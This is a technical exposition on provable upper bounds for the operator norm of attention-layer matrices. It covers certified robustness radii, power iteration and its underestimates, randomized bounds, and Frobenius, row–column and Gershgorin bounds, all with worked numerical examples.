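# Provable Upper Bounds on the Operator Norm of Attention Layers

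## Operator norms, certificates and the matrices of an attention layer

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Numerical analysts use it to bound how much errors grow in a calculation, and machine-learning researchers use it to bound how far a neural network's output can move when its input changes slightly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a proof that small disturbances cannot change a transformer's answer needs an upper bound on the operator norm of each matrix involved. These bounds are harder to find for attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text, than for older kinds of network, because one of the matrices in an attention layer changes with the input.

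### Lengths, singular values and norms

The length of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its length by a factor that depends on the vector's direction. Let A be the matrix with first row (3, 1) and second row (0, 2). It sends (1, 0) to (3, 0), which is three times as long, and (0, 1) to (1, 2), which is about 2.236 times as long. It stretches the unit vector (0.882, 0.472), which lies between these two, even more, sending it to (3.117, 0.944), which has length 3.257. The operator norm of A is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, and this vector attains it, so the norm is 3.257.

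A maps the circle of all vectors of length 1 to an ellipse with half-axes of 3.257 and 1.842. These are the singular values of A, written σ1 and σ2 from the largest down. The operator norm always equals σ1 and is often called the spectral norm. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) Here the Gram matrix has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5), and its eigenvalues are 7 ± √13, or 10.606 and 3.394. The largest entry and the largest eigenvalue of A itself are both 3, so either would underestimate the operator norm.

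The Frobenius norm is much easier to compute. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for A is √(9 + 1 + 0 + 4) = √14, about 3.742. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than σ1.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is 2 for A. Rank is a crude measure, because the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1 also has rank 2 even though it flattens the plane almost onto a line. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines the stable rank as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm. The stable rank always lies between 1 and the rank, and it distinguishes these two matrices, since it is 1.0001 for the diagonal matrix and 14/10.606 = 1.320 for A. It is useful here because the Frobenius norm is exactly √(stable rank) times the operator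 norm. This factor is only 1.149 for A, but it is 27.7 for the 768 × 768 identity matrix, whose operator norm is 1.

### The Lipschitz constant and the certified radius

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to a general function f. It is the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, and it equals the operator norm when f is multiplication by a matrix. A local Lipschitz constant only requires the inequality to hold over a limited set of inputs, such as a ball around one input. If f is differentiable and has a finite Lipschitz constant, L is the largest operator norm that its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, takes at any input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) starts from this result.

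Suppose now that a network F computes a score for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score. In a language model the possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Let c be the winning answer at input x, and let the margin be its score minus the best rival score. If the input moves by δ, the vector of scores moves by some vector u with ‖u‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖. The gap between c and a rival j changes by u_c − u_j. For a given length of u, this does the most damage when the whole movement goes into these two scores in equal parts, with c's score falling by ‖u‖/√2 and j's rising by as much. The gap then shrinks by √2·‖u‖, and so by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The answer stays the same as long as

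‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, meaning that no smaller change to the input can alter the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it.

Because L is in the denominator of the certified radius, underestimating L can make a certificate false, while overestimating it only makes the radius smaller than necessary. Consider a network that takes a single number x and gives the two scores 2x and −2x. Its Lipschitz constant is √8, about 2.828. At x = 1 the margin is 4 and the certified radius is 1, which is exactly the distance to x = 0, where the answer flips. Using L = 2 by mistake would give a radius of 1.414. That certificate is false because x = −0.2 lies within that distance of 1 and the network answers differently there. With L = 4 the radius is 0.707, which is valid but shorter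 than it could be.

The radius can be too short even when L is exact. If the matrix A itself acts as a two-answer classifier, its scores at the input (1, 1) are 4 and 2, and the formula gives a radius of 2/(√2·3.257) = 0.434. The nearest input at which the scores tie is 0.632 away, because the direction that A stretches most is not the one that closes the gap between the scores fastest. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second condition that corrects this by replacing √2 and the last layer's norm with the length of the difference between two rows of the last layer. For A that difference is (3, −1), with length 3.162, so the radius is 0.632.

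A certificate stays valid if it overestimates the operator norm, but a large overestimate makes the certified radius very small. For a small image classifier without special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of only 0.012, while the deceptive changes found by an attack program had a median size of 0.97. The true median size of the smallest deceptive change lies somewhere between these two figures.

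*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the ball. Words also have no built-in Euclidean distance, so for text the distances are between the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes another measure, the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

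### One attention head

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Researchers therefore usually derive an upper bound from the norms of the network's matrices. For a transformer, this requires examining what an attention layer computes.

A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A text of n tokens enters as a matrix X with n rows, each row a vector of d numbers standing for one token. A head has three weight matrices with d rows and d_k columns, called W_Q, W_K and W_V, and an output matrix W_O with d_k rows and d columns. It first computes queries, keys and values:

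Q = X·W_Q, K = X·W_K, V = X·W_V.

The attention scores are the products of every query with every key, divided by a constant that keeps them from growing with d_k:

S = Q·Kᵀ / √d_k.

Softmax then acts on each row of S separately. It replaces every score by its exponential and divides by the row's total. The result is the attention matrix P, which has n rows and n columns. Its entries are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so row i is a set of weights that says how much each token contributes to position i. The head's output is the weighted mixture of the values, sent through the output matrix:

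output = P·V·W_O = P·X·(W_V·W_O).

Kim and colleagues write the last step slightly differently, placing the outputs of all heads side by side and multiplying by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's output by its slice and adding the products gives the same result.

In this form, the four weight matrices appear only in two products. The query–key matrix W_Q·W_Kᵀ determines the score for each pair of tokens, since S = X·(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)·Xᵀ / √d_k. The value–output product W_V·W_O determines what a token contributes once it has a weight. Treating each product as a single matrix can give a tighter bound, because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms and is often much smaller.

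The third matrix whose norm matters is the attention matrix P. The weights are fixed after training, so their norms need to be calculated only once, but P must be recalculated for each text. If we use A as a small query–key matrix, with the division by √d_k already done, then the scores for two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the entries of A. Softmax turns them into a P with rows (0.881, 0.119) and (0.119, 0.881), whose operator norm is 1. With the same A, tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0) give scores of 12 and 6 in the first row and 6 and 3 in the second. Nearly all the attention in both rows now falls on the first token, and the operator norm of P rises to 1.380.

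A bound that holds for all inputs must therefore account for every possible P and for how fast P changes with the tokens. Kim and colleagues proved that this rate of change has no upper limit when the inputs are unbounded.

### What the exact norm costs

The obvious way to compute the operator norm of a fixed matrix is a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a product U·Σ·Vᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal, the largest of which is the operator norm. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the standard algorithms take a number of operations proportional to m·n·min(m, n). For a square matrix this is m³, the figure that Luo and colleagues give, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight.

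This is practical for a single weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires some multiple of 69 billion operations, which is not much for modern hardware. But multiplying the same matrix by one vector takes only about 17 million operations, roughly four thousand times fewer, and faster methods need only a few such multiplications.

The difference starts to matter when the calculation must be repeated. The weights change at every training step, so a method that keeps norms small during training needs a new value each time. Large models have thousands of heads, each with its own query–key and value–output products. The attention matrix is even harder to handle because it grows with the text. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) puts the practical limit for direct methods on standard hardware at a matrix size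 of about 100,000. A text of 100,000 tokens has an attention matrix of that size for every head, and each new text requires a new calculation.

A looser bound that takes far fewer operations than a decomposition may also be preferable when the goal is a short proof. Some researchers measure the length of a proof about a model by the computation needed to check it, and by that measure a decomposition lengthens the proof even if it runs in a second.

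### Estimates, probable bounds and sound bounds

Cheap methods differ in how much one may conclude from their output.

An estimate is usually close to the true value but isn't guaranteed to lie above or below it. The operator norm of a weight matrix A is usually estimated by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by AᵀA. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, which is dangerous for a certificate because a certificate needs an upper bound. CLEVER, a method for whole networks, samples the network's steepness at points near an input and extrapolates to the maximum. Luo and colleagues note that this yields tighter values but no formal certificate. Even a singular value decomposition done on a computer gives an estimate, though an excellent one, until someone accounts for the rounding error.

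Some randomized methods do better and give a number that is at least as large as the true norm with a stated probability. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive one from power iteration. Let R_k be the estimate of σ1² after k rounds from a random starting vector, and let Δ_k be the last change in that estimate multiplied by the number of columns. With a probability above 1 − √(2/π), about 20%, the error in R_k is smaller than

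(Δ_k + √(Δ_k·(4·R_k + Δ_k))) / 2.

A bound that holds with a probability of only 20 per cent becomes reliable if the procedure is repeated from 128 independent starting vectors and the largest result is kept. The chance that all 128 bounds are too low is below one in a trillion. *Randomized Local Model Order Reduction* (2017) contains another estimator of this type, in which the user chooses the failure probability in advance. Epperly and colleagues observe that for many randomized algorithms, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only slightly more computation than an ordinary one.

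A bound that holds with overwhelming probability may be enough for engineering. In a proof, it is weaker than a bound that holds for every input, and whoever checks the proof has to trust that the vectors were random and that nobody reran the program until it gave a conveniently small number.

A sound bound avoids both problems. It is a computed number together with a proof that it is at least as large as the true quantity for every input the method accepts. Soundness requires either more computing time or a looser bound. Epperly and colleagues report that, despite decades of searching, no deterministic algorithm for estimating the largest eigenvalue comes close to the speed of power iteration from a random start. The Frobenius norm is the simplest example of a sound bound. For the matrix A, it takes four squarings, three additions and a square root to compute, and it is 15% too high.

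## Power iteration and why its estimate is not an upper bound

The Frobenius norm never underestimates the operator norm, but it can be many times too large. Most people who need the norm of a weight matrix therefore use power iteration, which Müntz and von Mises developed in the early 20th century. Luo and colleagues describe it as the standard way to estimate the norm of a layer. It needs only a few matrix-vector multiplications and is usually accurate, but any error makes its estimate too low.

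### The algorithm

For a matrix A, power iteration runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting vector and divide it by its length, which gives a vector q of length 1.
2. Compute y = A·q.
3. Record ‖y‖ as the current estimate of σ1.
4. Compute Aᵀ·y and divide it by its length. The result is the new q.
5. Go back to line 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the estimate has almost stopped changing.

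Every estimate is the length of A·q for some vector q of length 1. The operator norm is the greatest length of A·q over all such q, so no estimate can exceed it.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) warns that the intermediate values of power iteration may not be upper bounds. In exact arithmetic, an intermediate value is an upper bound only if it equals σ1.

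The estimates rise towards σ1 because each round turns the vector towards the direction that A stretches most. Any vector is a weighted sum of the right singular vectors, which are the perpendicular directions that A stretches by σ1, σ2 and so on. Multiplying by A and then by Aᵀ multiplies the i-th component by σi², so the component along the top direction grows relative to the others. Dividing the vector by its length keeps the numbers from overflowing.

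For the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), each round shrinks the second component relative to the first by a factor of 3.394/10.606, or 0.320. Starting from (0, 1), the first four rounds give these values:

| Round | q | Estimate of σ1 | Amount below 3.257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.236 | 31% |
| 2 | (0.514, 0.857) | 2.951 | 9.4% |
| 3 | (0.777, 0.629) | 3.217 | 1.2% |
| 4 | (0.851, 0.525) | 3.252 | 0.13% |

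Suppose someone stops after the second round and uses 2.951 in a certificate. With A as a two-answer classifier at the input (1, 1), the certified radius becomes 2/(√2·2.951) = 0.479, which is 10% longer than the correct value of 0.434. The certificate is still true in this case because the nearest tie is 0.632 away, but the estimate did not guarantee that. The errors also compound when a bound for a whole network multiplies the norms of its matrices. If twelve norms are each 9.4% too low, their product is 31% of the correct value and the radius is more than three times too long.

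More rounds reduce the error, but no number of rounds is certain to remove it. Kireeva and Tropp (2024), in *Randomized Matrix Computations*, note that a theorem of Abel's implies that no finite sequence of arithmetic operations yields the largest eigenvalue of a general matrix exactly. Every method has to approximate, so a proof depends on whether the approximation lies above or below the true value.

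### Slow convergence and missed directions

The number of rounds needed depends on the ratio of σ2 to σ1. Kireeva and Tropp show that the error in estimating σ1² eventually shrinks by a factor of (σ2/σ1)⁴ per round if the starting vector has a component along each of the top two directions and σ3 is smaller than σ2. For A this factor is 0.102, so each round adds about one correct decimal digit. If σ2 is 99% of σ1, the factor is 0.961 and each further digit takes about 57 rounds.

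A second singular value close to the first causes only a small error on its own. If σ2 is 1% below σ1, an estimate that has reached σ2 is only 1% too low. The estimate is worse when thousands of singular values lie moderately below σ1, because a random starting vector in a large space lies almost entirely in directions other than the top singular vector.

Power iteration can also miss the top direction entirely. Take the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose operator norm is 3, and start at (0, 1). The first round gives 2 and leaves the vector unchanged, so every later round also gives 2. On most matrices, rounding errors would eventually add a small component along the top direction, and the estimate would recover. That doesn't happen here because each round multiplies the vector's first entry by 9, which keeps it at exactly zero even in floating-point arithmetic.

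Such an underestimate can produce a false certificate. Let B be the matrix with rows (3, 2)/√2 and (−3, 2)/√2. Its singular values are also 3 and 2, and power iteration from (0, 1) again gives 2 at every step. If B is a two-class classifier, its scores at (1, 0) are 2.121 and −2.121. Using the true norm, 3, gives a certified radius of 1, which is exactly the distance to the nearest tie. Using 2 instead gives a radius of 1.5, but the classifier's answer is different at (−0.2, 0), which is only 1.2 away.

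Tsuzuku and colleagues ran into this failure while training networks. To save time, they reused the vector from one training step in the next. Batch-normalisation layers rescale each coordinate separately, so they act as diagonal matrices, and in these layers the vector converged to one with a single nonzero coordinate. It stayed that way however much the other scaling factors changed, so the estimate would have missed any other factor that became the largest. To fix this, they added a small perturbation to the vector in every round.

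### Stable readings and small residuals

Most programs stop once the estimate barely changes between updates. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2 shows why this rule is unsafe. If the starting vector is (0.000001, 1), the first component grows by a factor of 2.25 relative to the second with each update of q. After ten updates the estimate is still 2.0000 to four decimals. Any reasonable stopping rule would have accepted 2 long before the estimate reached 2.535 after 17 updates and 3.0000 after 25.

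Numerical analysts often check an approximate eigenvector by its residual, which here is

r = ‖AᵀA·q − s²·q‖,

where s = ‖A·q‖ is the current estimate. If c_i is the component of q along the i-th singular vector, then

r² = c_1²·(σ1² − s²)² + c_2²·(σ2² − s²)² + …

Because the squares c_i² add up to 1, r² is a weighted average of the squared distances between the σ_i² and s², so at least one σ_i² must lie within r of s². A small residual therefore proves that some singular value is close to s, but not that it is the largest. When power iteration on the diagonal matrix starts at (0, 1), the residual is zero and the estimate is too low by a third.

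The Frobenius norm can sometimes provide the missing upper bound. Its square is the sum of all the σi², so if one of them lies within r of s², each of the others is at most ‖A‖_F² − s² + r. After the fourth round for A, s² is 10.579, r is 0.440 and ‖A‖_F² is 14. One squared singular value is therefore at most 11.019 and the other at most 3.861, which proves that σ1 ≤ 3.320, apart from rounding error. This bound is only 2% too high. But this method can identify the top singular value only when s² is more than half of ‖A‖_F², which requires a stable rank below 2. For the diagonal matrix, the remainder is 13 − 4 = 9, so another singular value could be as large as 3, which is the value that power iteration missed.

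### What a random start guarantees

Epperly and colleagues note that every fixed starting vector fails on some matrix, namely one whose top direction is perpendicular to it. The usual remedy is to draw each entry of the starting vector independently from a standard normal distribution. The chance that such a vector is exactly perpendicular to the top direction is zero, so the estimate converges to σ1 with probability one.

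That leaves open how far the estimate may be from σ1 after a given number of rounds. Kireeva and Tropp give two answers, both adapted from results that Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved in 1992. Let n be the number of columns of the matrix, let s_t be the estimate after t updates of q, and let e_t = 1 − s_t²/σ1² be the relative error in the squared norm. If σ2 is smaller than σ1, the average of e_t over random starts satisfies

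average of e_t ≤ √(2n)·(σ2/σ1)^(2t).

For a matrix with 4,096 columns and σ2 = 0.9·σ1, this bound falls below 1% after 44 updates. For the first 21 updates it is above 1, which is uninformative because e_t never exceeds 1.

Kireeva and Tropp call this initial stretch a burn-in period. It occurs because the top direction makes up only a small share of a random starting vector. On average, that direction accounts for 1/n of the vector's squared length, and it can account for much less. *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently* (2011) proves that this share is at least s/n with probability at least 1 − (2/π + 2)·s^(1/3), for any small number s. For s equal to one millionth, the probability is at least 97%. Power iteration may have to amplify a component that small before its estimate begins to improve.

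In practice, someone who doesn't know σ1 usually doesn't know σ2/σ1 either. The second result needs no gap between them:

average of e_t ≤ (1 + ln √(2n) + ln t) / t.

The proof splits the squared singular values at some fraction β of σ1². A vector made up of directions above the split gives an error of at most 1 − β. The contribution from directions below the split shrinks with each update and is at most √(2n)·e^(−(1−β)t) after t updates. Choosing the β that minimises the sum of these two terms gives the stated bound. The bound is valid for every matrix but shrinks slowly. With 4,096 columns, it takes about 1,270 updates to reach 1%.

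Practitioners use far fewer rounds. Kim and colleagues cite experiments by Behrmann and colleagues in which five rounds were accurate enough for fully connected and convolutional networks. With 4,096 columns and five rounds, the gap-free bound is above 1, and so is the gap-dependent bound if σ2 is 0.9·σ1. The case for five rounds therefore rests on experiments with particular networks, and attention layers may behave differently.

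The Lanczos method gives a more accurate estimate than power iteration from the same multiplications. Power iteration discards each vector once it has the next one, while Lanczos keeps them all (or the equivalent information) and finds the combination that A stretches most. For the related task of approximating a matrix by one of low rank, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Improved Analyses of the Randomized Power Method and Block Lanczos Method*, compare the two approaches without assuming a gap between singular values. To reach a relative error ε, the power method needs a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/ε, while a block version of Lanczos needs a number proportional to (log n)/√ε. At an error of 1%, block Lanczos therefore needs roughly a tenth as many rounds, ignoring constants. The Lanczos estimate is still the factor by which A stretches an actual vector, so it also approaches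 σ1 from below.

The dependence on log n is unavoidable. Epperly and colleagues report a proof that, in the worst case, any method that works through matrix–vector products needs roughly log n of them to get within even a constant factor of the norm.

### From an estimate to a probable upper bound

Markov's inequality converts an error bound that holds on average into an upper bound that holds with a stated probability. It states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds ten times its average with probability at most one in ten. After 1,270 updates with 4,096 columns, the average error is at most 1%, so the error exceeds 10% in at most one run in ten. Dividing the estimate by √0.9, which raises it by 5.4%, therefore gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 90%. Running from two independent starts and keeping the larger result raises this probability to 99%, and twelve starts reduce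 the chance of failure to one in a trillion.

The difficulty is that two starts on a square matrix of this size take about 5,000 matrix-vector multiplications, or some 86 billion operations, which is comparable to a full singular value decomposition. Martinsson and Tropp (2020), in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, recommend multiplying the matrix by several random vectors at once. On modern hardware this can take about as long as using one vector, and it makes success much more likely.

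Another approach takes much less computation. It multiplies A by one random vector X with standard normal entries, then multiplies the length of the result by a factor θ. The component of X along the top direction is a standard normal number g, and ‖A·X‖ is at least σ1·|g|. Therefore θ·‖A·X‖ can fall below σ1 only if |g| is smaller than 1/θ, which has a probability of at most √(2/π)/θ, or about 0.8/θ. With one vector, a failure rate of 1% requires θ = 80. Using the largest result from k independent vectors lowers the failure probability to at most (0.8/θ)^k, so with three vectors, θ = 2.17 is enough for a failure rate of 5%.

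This bound is loose when the stable rank is high. The average of ‖A·X‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, so the length of A·X is typically near √(stable rank) times σ1 before scaling. Using more vectors doesn't remove this looseness, because θ cannot fall below 0.8. For the 768 × 768 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the bound stays above about 22 however many vectors one uses.

Scaling up the result of power iteration has the opposite weakness. For a random vector Y, the ratio ‖AᵀA·Y‖/‖A·Y‖ equals σ1 exactly after a single step if A has rank one, but it may fall well short of σ1 as the stable rank ρ grows. Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, prove that θ times this ratio fails to exceed σ1 with probability at most P(Z² < (ρ − 1)/(θ² − 1)), where Z is a standard normal variable. For the matrix A, whose stable rank is 1.32, a failure rate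 of 5% requires θ = 9.1. If the stable rank is unknown, one has to assume the worst case, ρ = n, which requires θ of about 1,020 for 4,096 columns.

Naumov and colleagues combine the two quantities in an estimator that they call Counterbalance. It uses two independent random vectors X₁ and X₂ and three multiplications:

T = θ·√( (‖AᵀA·X₁‖/‖A·X₁‖)² + ‖A·X₂‖² ).

When the stable rank is near 1, ‖A·X₂‖ may happen to be close to zero, but the ratio is likely to be close to σ1. When the stable rank is high, the ratio may be too small, but ‖A·X₂‖ is almost certainly larger than σ1. The two terms are rarely both too small, so a modest θ is enough for every matrix: 1.76 for a failure rate of 5%, 3.00 for 1% and 6.45 for 0.1%. The hardest matrices at the 5% level have a stable rank of about 1.16. Repeating the estimate increases confidence more effectively than raising θ. Three independent runs with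 θ = 1.40, keeping the largest result, fail less than 0.1% of the time.

Naumov and colleagues tested the estimator on matrices with an operator norm of 1, at a target failure rate of 5%. The table gives the mean absolute error of each bound. The last column is computed as √(stable rank) − 1.

| Test matrix | Stable rank | Three random vectors | Counterbalance | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
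| Exponential of a thesaurus graph | 1.004 | 3.35 | 1.28 | 0.002 |
| One singular value of 1, ten of 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Hilbert matrix | 1.15 | 2.04 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| One singular value of 1, ten of 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.77 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| Derivative of a matrix exponential | 40 | 13.46 | 8.65 | 5.3 |
| Jacobian of a convolutional layer | 220 | 36.78 | 25.82 | 13.8 |

Counterbalance has a smaller error than using three random vectors in every row, and its observed failure rate was at most 4.5%, within its target. A competing bound based on the Lanczos method was tighter for the last three matrices and looser for the first three.

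But the plain Frobenius norm does better than Counterbalance throughout, and it cannot fail. There is no reason to prefer Counterbalance when a matrix's entries are in memory, as they are for a weight matrix. Counterbalance is meant for matrices that are only available through products with vectors, such as the Jacobian of a layer, which software can multiply by a vector without writing out its entries. Even then, the result only applies to the Jacobian at one input, and a certificate needs a bound for every input within the radius.

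### Where power iteration is the right tool

Few methods suit training better than power iteration, because an occasional underestimate does little harm there. Five rounds on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix take about 170 million operations, a tiny fraction of what a decomposition takes. Power iteration is also differentiable, as Luo and colleagues point out, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the estimate and adjust the weights to keep the norm small.

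Reusing the vector from the previous training step reduces the computation further. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) argues that weights change so little between steps that a few rounds per step are enough. This is usually right, but it can fail, as the frozen vectors in Tsuzuku and colleagues' batch-normalisation layers show. The same paper applies power iteration to products of several matrices by multiplying a vector by each matrix in turn, which would also work for the query–key and value–output products of an attention head.

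A loose upper bound can be worse than an estimate during training. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) describes layers that divide by the norm of their own weights. If the norm is overestimated, the layer shrinks its input more than necessary, which makes the network less expressive. The paper therefore uses power iteration in training. For certification, it requires the iteration to have converged, which is practical because each layer then needs only one calculation.

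*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) makes a similar division, accepting estimates in training as long as a true upper bound, computed afterwards, certifies the finished model. This is sound if the final number is an upper bound, but more rounds of power iteration don't guarantee that. Passing a convergence test doesn't either, because the estimate can converge to the wrong singular value. A converged estimate is still a good guess, and one can raise it slightly and then factorise a related matrix to prove that the result is at least as large as σ1.

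## Bounds read from the entries: Frobenius, row and column sums, Gershgorin

Power iteration approaches the operator norm from below, so its result needs a separate proof before a certificate can use it. Three older inequalities give a sound upper bound directly, without a starting vector or convergence. The first uses the Frobenius norm, the second uses sums of absolute values along rows and columns, and the third applies Gershgorin's theorem to the Gram matrix to get a similar bound. All three hold for every matrix, but for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix the bound can be anywhere from exact to 64 times the true norm.

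### The Frobenius norm

Each entry of A·v is the product of one row of A with v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the length of that row times the length of v. Squaring the entries and adding them up gives

‖A·v‖² ≤ (sum of the squared row lengths)·‖v‖² = ‖A‖_F²·‖v‖²,

and therefore σ1 ≤ ‖A‖_F. For a matrix with m rows and n columns this takes m·n multiplications, which is about half of one round of power iteration.

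The Frobenius norm equals the operator norm only if the matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. Otherwise it is too high by a factor of √(stable rank), which can reach √min(m, n) for an m × n matrix. For the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), it is 15% too high. The matrix C with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2) stretches every vector by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.236, but its Frobenius norm is √10 ≈ 3.162, which is 41% too high.

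### Row sums and column sums

Let r be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and c the largest in any column. Then σ1 ≤ √(r·c).

To prove this, write each |a_ij|·|v_j| as √|a_ij| times √|a_ij|·|v_j| and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to row i:

(A·v)_i² ≤ (Σ_j |a_ij|)·(Σ_j |a_ij|·v_j²) ≤ r·Σ_j |a_ij|·v_j².

When we add the inequalities for all rows, the coefficient of v_j² on the right is r times the sum of the absolute values in column j, which is at most r·c. So ‖A·v‖² ≤ r·c·‖v‖².

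A has row sums of 4 and 2 and column sums of 3 and 3, so the bound is √12 ≈ 3.464. Every row and column of C has an absolute sum of 3, so the bound is 3. Computing the bound takes about 2·m·n additions and almost no multiplications.

This bound is exact for a matrix with nonnegative entries whose row sums are all equal and whose column sums are all equal, because the all-ones vector attains it. For the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix, for example, the bound gives the correct value, 1, while the Frobenius norm is 64.

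The Frobenius norm is better when one heavy row and one heavy column determine r and c. Let u be the vector whose first entry is 10 and whose other 100 entries are 1. The matrix u·uᵀ has rank one, so its Frobenius norm equals its operator norm, 200. Its largest row sum and largest column sum are both 10·110 = 1,100, so the row–column bound is 1,100. Both bounds are sound and take little compute, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

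### Gershgorin's theorem on the Gram matrix

Gershgorin showed in 1931 that every eigenvalue of a square matrix M lies in a disc centred at one of the diagonal entries m_ii, with radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i.

The proof is short. Let λ be an eigenvalue with eigenvector v, and let v_i be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Row i of the equation M·v = λ·v is

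(λ − m_ii)·v_i = Σ_{j≠i} m_ij·v_j.

Dividing by v_i leaves factors v_j/v_i on the right, each at most 1 in absolute value, so λ differs from m_ii by at most Σ_{j≠i} |m_ij|.

The operator norm is a singular value, so the theorem has to go to work on the Gram matrix G = AᵀA, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of A. The diagonal entries of G are the squared lengths of A's columns and are never negative. The right-hand edge of each disc is therefore the absolute sum of the whole row, and

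σ1 ≤ √(largest absolute row sum of AᵀA).

The Gram matrix of A has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5). Its discs reach from 6 to 12 and from 2 to 8, so the bound is √12 = 3.464, the same as the row–column bound. The columns of C are perpendicular, so its Gram matrix is 5 times the identity. Both discs shrink to the point 5, and the bound is √5 = 2.236, which is exact, as it is for any matrix with perpendicular columns.

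The Gram bound is never worse than the row–column bound. For every row i of G,

Σ_j |G_ij| = Σ_j |Σ_k a_ki·a_kj| ≤ Σ_k |a_ki|·(Σ_j |a_kj|) ≤ r·Σ_k |a_ki| ≤ r·c.

The Gram bound improves on the row–column bound for two main reasons. Products with opposite signs can cancel inside an entry of G, as 2·1 and (−1)·2 do for C. G also combines the actual rows, whereas the row–column bound replaces every row sum with the largest one. For u·uᵀ, the Gram bound is √220,000, about 469, which is less than half the row–column bound but still more than twice the Frobenius norm.

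Forming G requires a matrix multiplication, which takes m·n² scalar multiplications, or about half as many if the program uses the symmetry of G. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 34 to 69 billion, against 17 million for the Frobenius norm. The weight matrices of a single attention head are much narrower. For one with 4,096 rows and 64 columns, forming G takes only about 17 million multiplications. If a matrix is wider than it is tall, G can be replaced by AAᵀ, which is smaller and has the same non-zero eigenvalues.

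Applying Gershgorin's theorem to A itself, without this multiplication, would bound only the eigenvalues of A, which can be far smaller than its singular values. For example, if every token attends only to the first, the n × n attention matrix has ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. Every row sums to 1 and no eigenvalue is larger than 1, but the matrix sends (1, 0, …, 0) to (1, 1, …, 1), so its operator norm is √n, or 64 for n = 4,096.

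Using Gershgorin discs directly to bound the norm gives a wrong answer for A. A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so the discs can also be computed from the columns. For A, these discs extend no further than 3 from the origin, but the true norm is 3.257. The method is safe for symmetric matrices, because their singular values are the absolute values of their eigenvalues.

### How loose the bounds can get

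The Frobenius norm of an n × n matrix A is at most √n times its operator norm σ1. The row–column bound is also at most √n σ1, because the absolute values of the entries in any row or column sum to at most √n times that row or column's Euclidean norm, which is at most σ1.

The Gram bound is much tighter in the worst case. Each row of G has Euclidean norm at most σ1², so its absolute sum is at most √n·σ1². Taking square roots, the Gram bound is at most n^(1/4)·σ1. It can therefore overestimate σ1 by a factor of at most 8 instead of 64 for 4,096 columns, and at most 2.83 instead of 8 for the 64 columns of a single head.

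Some matrices come close to this ceiling. Let H be a symmetric 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entries of ±1/64, perpendicular rows, and as many positive as negative entries on its diagonal. Such matrices exist and are scaled Hadamard matrices. Then (I + H)/2 is a projection that leaves vectors in a 2,048-dimensional subspace unchanged and sends vectors perpendicular to it to zero. Its norm is 1, but its Gram bound is 5.70.

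The table compares the bounds. The random matrix has independent normal entries with variance 1/4,096, and its values are approximate.

| Matrix | Operator norm | Frobenius | Row–column | Gram row sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.257 | 3.742 | 3.464 | 3.464 |
| C | 2.236 | 3.162 | 3 | 2.236 |
| u·uᵀ, 101 × 101 | 200 | 200 | 1,100 | 469 |
| Identity, 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, 4,096 × 4,096 | 2 | 64 | 53 | 7.4 |
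| Projection (I + H)/2 | 1 | 45.3 | 32.5 | 5.70 |

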